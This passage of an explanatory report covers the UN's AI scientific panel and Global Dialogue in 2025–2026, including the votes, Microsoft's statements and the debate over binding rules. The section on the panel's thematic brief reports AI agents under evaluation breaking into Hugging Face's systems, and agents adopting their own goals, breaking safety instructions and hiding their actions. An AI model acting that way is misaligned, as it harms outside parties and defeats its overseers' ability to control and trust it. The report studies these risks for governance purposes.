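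The final report does not show how much influence Crampton had. It supports interoperability and scientific consensus, which Microsoft favoured, but so did many governments, and it leaves out the licensing that Microsoft had proposed. There is no public evidence that Crampton steered a recommendation in the company's favour. The UN could reduce concern about such influence in future groups by publishing members' financial interests and recording which discussions they stayed out of.

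## The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, 2025 to 2026

The Global Digital Compact committed governments to a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue without settling how either would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus on 26 August 2025.

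The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned this limit only when describing the Compact. By July negotiators had applied it directly to both institutions, and it stayed in the final text.

### The 2025 resolution

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. UN employees cannot serve. Employees of AI companies are eligible, and up to two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, so one company could in theory have two people on the panel.

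Candidates must disclose all their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep disclosing them. The Assembly did not say who should judge a conflict, whether the public should see the disclosures, or when a member should stay out of a discussion.

The panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

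The Dialogue takes place once a year, for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and civil society meet alongside an existing UN event, hear the panel's report and discuss subjects such as safety, human rights and the interoperability of rules. Two co-chairs then write a summary, so the participants don't have to negotiate a text.

The second Dialogue, in 2027, will go slightly further than the first, as its co-chairs will consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will contribute to a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

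The Assembly told the Secretary-General to use existing resources instead of providing a new budget. It also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. An AI company could therefore help pay for a panel that assesses the risks of its products.

### What survived of the Advisory Body's design

| Advisory Body's proposal | What the Assembly decided | Result |
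|---|---|---|
| Yearly report by independent experts | Yearly report by 40 experts | Survived |
| Extra reports on new dangers | Thematic briefs | Survived |
| Quarterly digests on AI for development | No mention | Dropped |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | One meeting a year | Weakened |
| Voluntary sharing of information about serious incidents | Sharing of "best practices and lessons learned" | Weakened |
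| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support from existing UN staff | Weakened |
| Standards exchange, training network, fund and data framework | None created by this resolution | Left out |

The resolution does not include a fund, but this is not a rejection, because the Compact had separately encouraged one. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does part of the work proposed for the AI office by coordinating the panel's secretariat, with staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

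The change on incidents may matter most for safety. If a developer loses control of a system, other governments and companies need to know quickly, and a general annual discussion of lessons is a poor substitute for a reporting channel.

### The vote of February 2026

The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

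The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote in August but now asked for one. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition.

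Neither institution can regulate anything, so the American objection overstates what the Assembly created. The objection is more persuasive as a worry about what might follow. Governments are due to seek common understandings in 2027, and some could use the panel's findings to justify laws that American companies would have to obey.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said that the expert helped manage a large state-owned bank and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not oppose one person without withholding support from the other 39. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

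Several American allies, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said they needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Britain asked the panel's members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Publishing them would be a sensible way to fill some of the gaps in the resolution.

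### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. It elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs, and released its first report on 1 July. The *Preliminary Report*'s main warning was that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. The members also wrote that governments need evidence to make good rules, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

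Bengio said science could not yet guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report also covered AI's uses in health, education and agriculture, and its effects on the economy, human rights and children.

In an early critique, *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that the report's definition of AI left out the people who develop and train the models. He compared the definition with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU, and warned that governments would copy the omission into policy. It is harder to hold a company responsible under a rule that treats AI as something that acts by itself. Salvaggio acknowledged that elsewhere in the report the panel's members had attributed harm mainly to decisions about design and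 deployment.

The panel's first thematic brief, on 21 September, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

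The members found that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. They were more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat uncertainty as evidence of safety.

The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the results but slows the work. The AI panel could publish within months of an incident at one of the best-known AI companies, but no government has committed itself to the panel's conclusions. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, described this trade-off before either publication, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argued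 that such panels need both freedom from political influence and enough political support for governments to use their work.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 80 of the 118 countries that the Advisory Body had found were part of no major AI initiative must therefore have taken part. Access has improved, although countries that attend a two-day meeting do not necessarily influence its result.

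The main product was the co-chairs' summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw views converging in four areas:

- AI could help development, but its benefits have to be weighed against its risks, and countries need skills and institutions as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and expertise determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
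- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and particularly children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to bring them together.

These points are broad enough that few governments would reject them, and the agreement on human rights may be weaker than it looks. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew and two other legal scholars compared countries' statements in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The scholars thought access to AI was the subject most likely to lead to commitments.

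The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs.

### Microsoft's statements

Microsoft's clearest written support for the panel came from Natasha Crampton, a former member of the Advisory Body. In February 2025, she wrote in Microsoft's *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit* that the company continued to support the UN as it set up the panel. The resolution came six months later, so she was endorsing the project and not its final terms. She also wanted research reviews to draw on work by national AI safety institutes and AI laboratories, as Microsoft had suggested in its 2024 book.

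It is not clear whether Chris Sharrock's team sent the UN written comments on the panel or the Dialogue. Speaking about AI policy in general at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025, Sharrock warned of an "exponential divergence" between rich countries and the Global South, according to GZERO Media. He also called for discussion between governments, companies and charities.

In November 2025, Microsoft commented on a different UN text, the draft outcome of a 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. In the draft, governments wrote that they were "concerned" about energy demand, including from AI. Microsoft wanted them to note instead that others had raised concerns. It also objected to a request for new international standards on sustainable digital products, because these "may introduce new obligations for the private sector", and preferred to support work on aligning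 existing reporting standards. The comments do not cover the panel or the Dialogue, but they show that Microsoft resisted particular duties on companies even though it generally supported the UN.

Brad Smith gave the warmest endorsement on 20 February 2026, at a UN session on the new panel during the AI summit in Delhi. The US government had voted against the panel's members eight days earlier. Smith argued that people often disagree about solutions because they have never agreed on the problem, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). He called a shared scientific understanding of AI "indispensable", wanted to connect it with "the global dialogue on governance", and promised Microsoft's "full energy and resources" to help. He did not name the panel, but the setting makes clear that he supported the UN's work on science and dialogue.

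Smith was sceptical about forecasts. He said he had asked Microsoft's Copilot to grade old predictions by people in the technology industry, and that the average mark was 25%. He thought it was more useful to understand what was changing each year. Bengio had told the same audience that governments need to pay attention to possible catastrophes before there is proof. Both men could support a panel but disagree about how much it should say about future systems.

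Microsoft's later remarks were less specific about the UN. In July 2026, a week after the Geneva meeting, its responsible AI chief said in Euronews' *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* (2026) that AI sovereignty "doesn't mean doing it alone". The remark concerned national policy, as sovereignty here means a country's control over the AI it relies on. During the General Assembly in September, Smith joined a general discussion about keeping AI under human control, GZERO Media's *How can AI enhance human progress?* (2026).

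### The two calls of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with nine other companies and six countries, including France and Canada. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

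John Frank's support for the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace, a separate agreement that he worked on, is not evidence of his view of this one.

The newer Paris Call is also separate from the UN process. Its promise of incident alerts goes further than the Assembly's plan for the Dialogue, but far fewer governments have joined the Call.

Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI. He also said AI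 companies should be accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres was asking for much more than the Assembly had agreed to in 2025. He asked for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons but left open whether the framework itself should be legally binding. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Microsoft's signature on the Paris Call does not show whether the company supports it.

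### Whether a process without binding power is useful

Supporters of the UN process can argue that governments need a common account of the facts before they can agree on rules. Many would otherwise depend on companies or larger states for advice. Guterres said in Delhi that shared methods for testing systems would make it easier for a start-up in New Delhi to sell abroad. And because the panel cannot impose anything, governments have less reason to control its findings. The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face is the best evidence for this view so far.

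People who want binding rules can use the same brief to argue that discussion isn't enough. The members found that a local failure could spread across borders, so one country's careful laws may not protect its citizens from a developer elsewhere. Nothing in the UN process could make that developer report an incident, accept an inspection or stop training a model. The panel also warned that clear evidence may come too late, and waiting for a yearly meeting to discuss it could add further delay.

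A treaty would be difficult because it would need the consent of the states where the leading developers work. Without the United States, it would leave many of the most capable systems outside its rules. The United States voted against the panel's members, even though the panel has no power over it. In September 2026, President Donald Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

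Opponents of a UN role can make a stronger case than the American speaker did in February. The UN includes governments that use AI to watch and censor their citizens, and seeking consensus could give them influence over standards in freer countries. The UN also has few technical staff of its own. National regulators and safety institutes can work directly with developers and enforce their decisions, and smaller groups of countries can move faster.

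This is a good argument against giving the UN power to license or inspect AI systems today, but a weak one against the panel, because any government can ignore a report it finds unconvincing. It also does not provide a way for countries outside the smaller groups to take part in decisions that affect them.

The UN process is valuable for its evidence and wide membership, but it is no substitute for enforceable rules on the most dangerous systems. National governments can write those rules now, using the panel's findings. The 2027 consultations will show whether the Dialogue can add anything firmer, such as a common way to report serious incidents.
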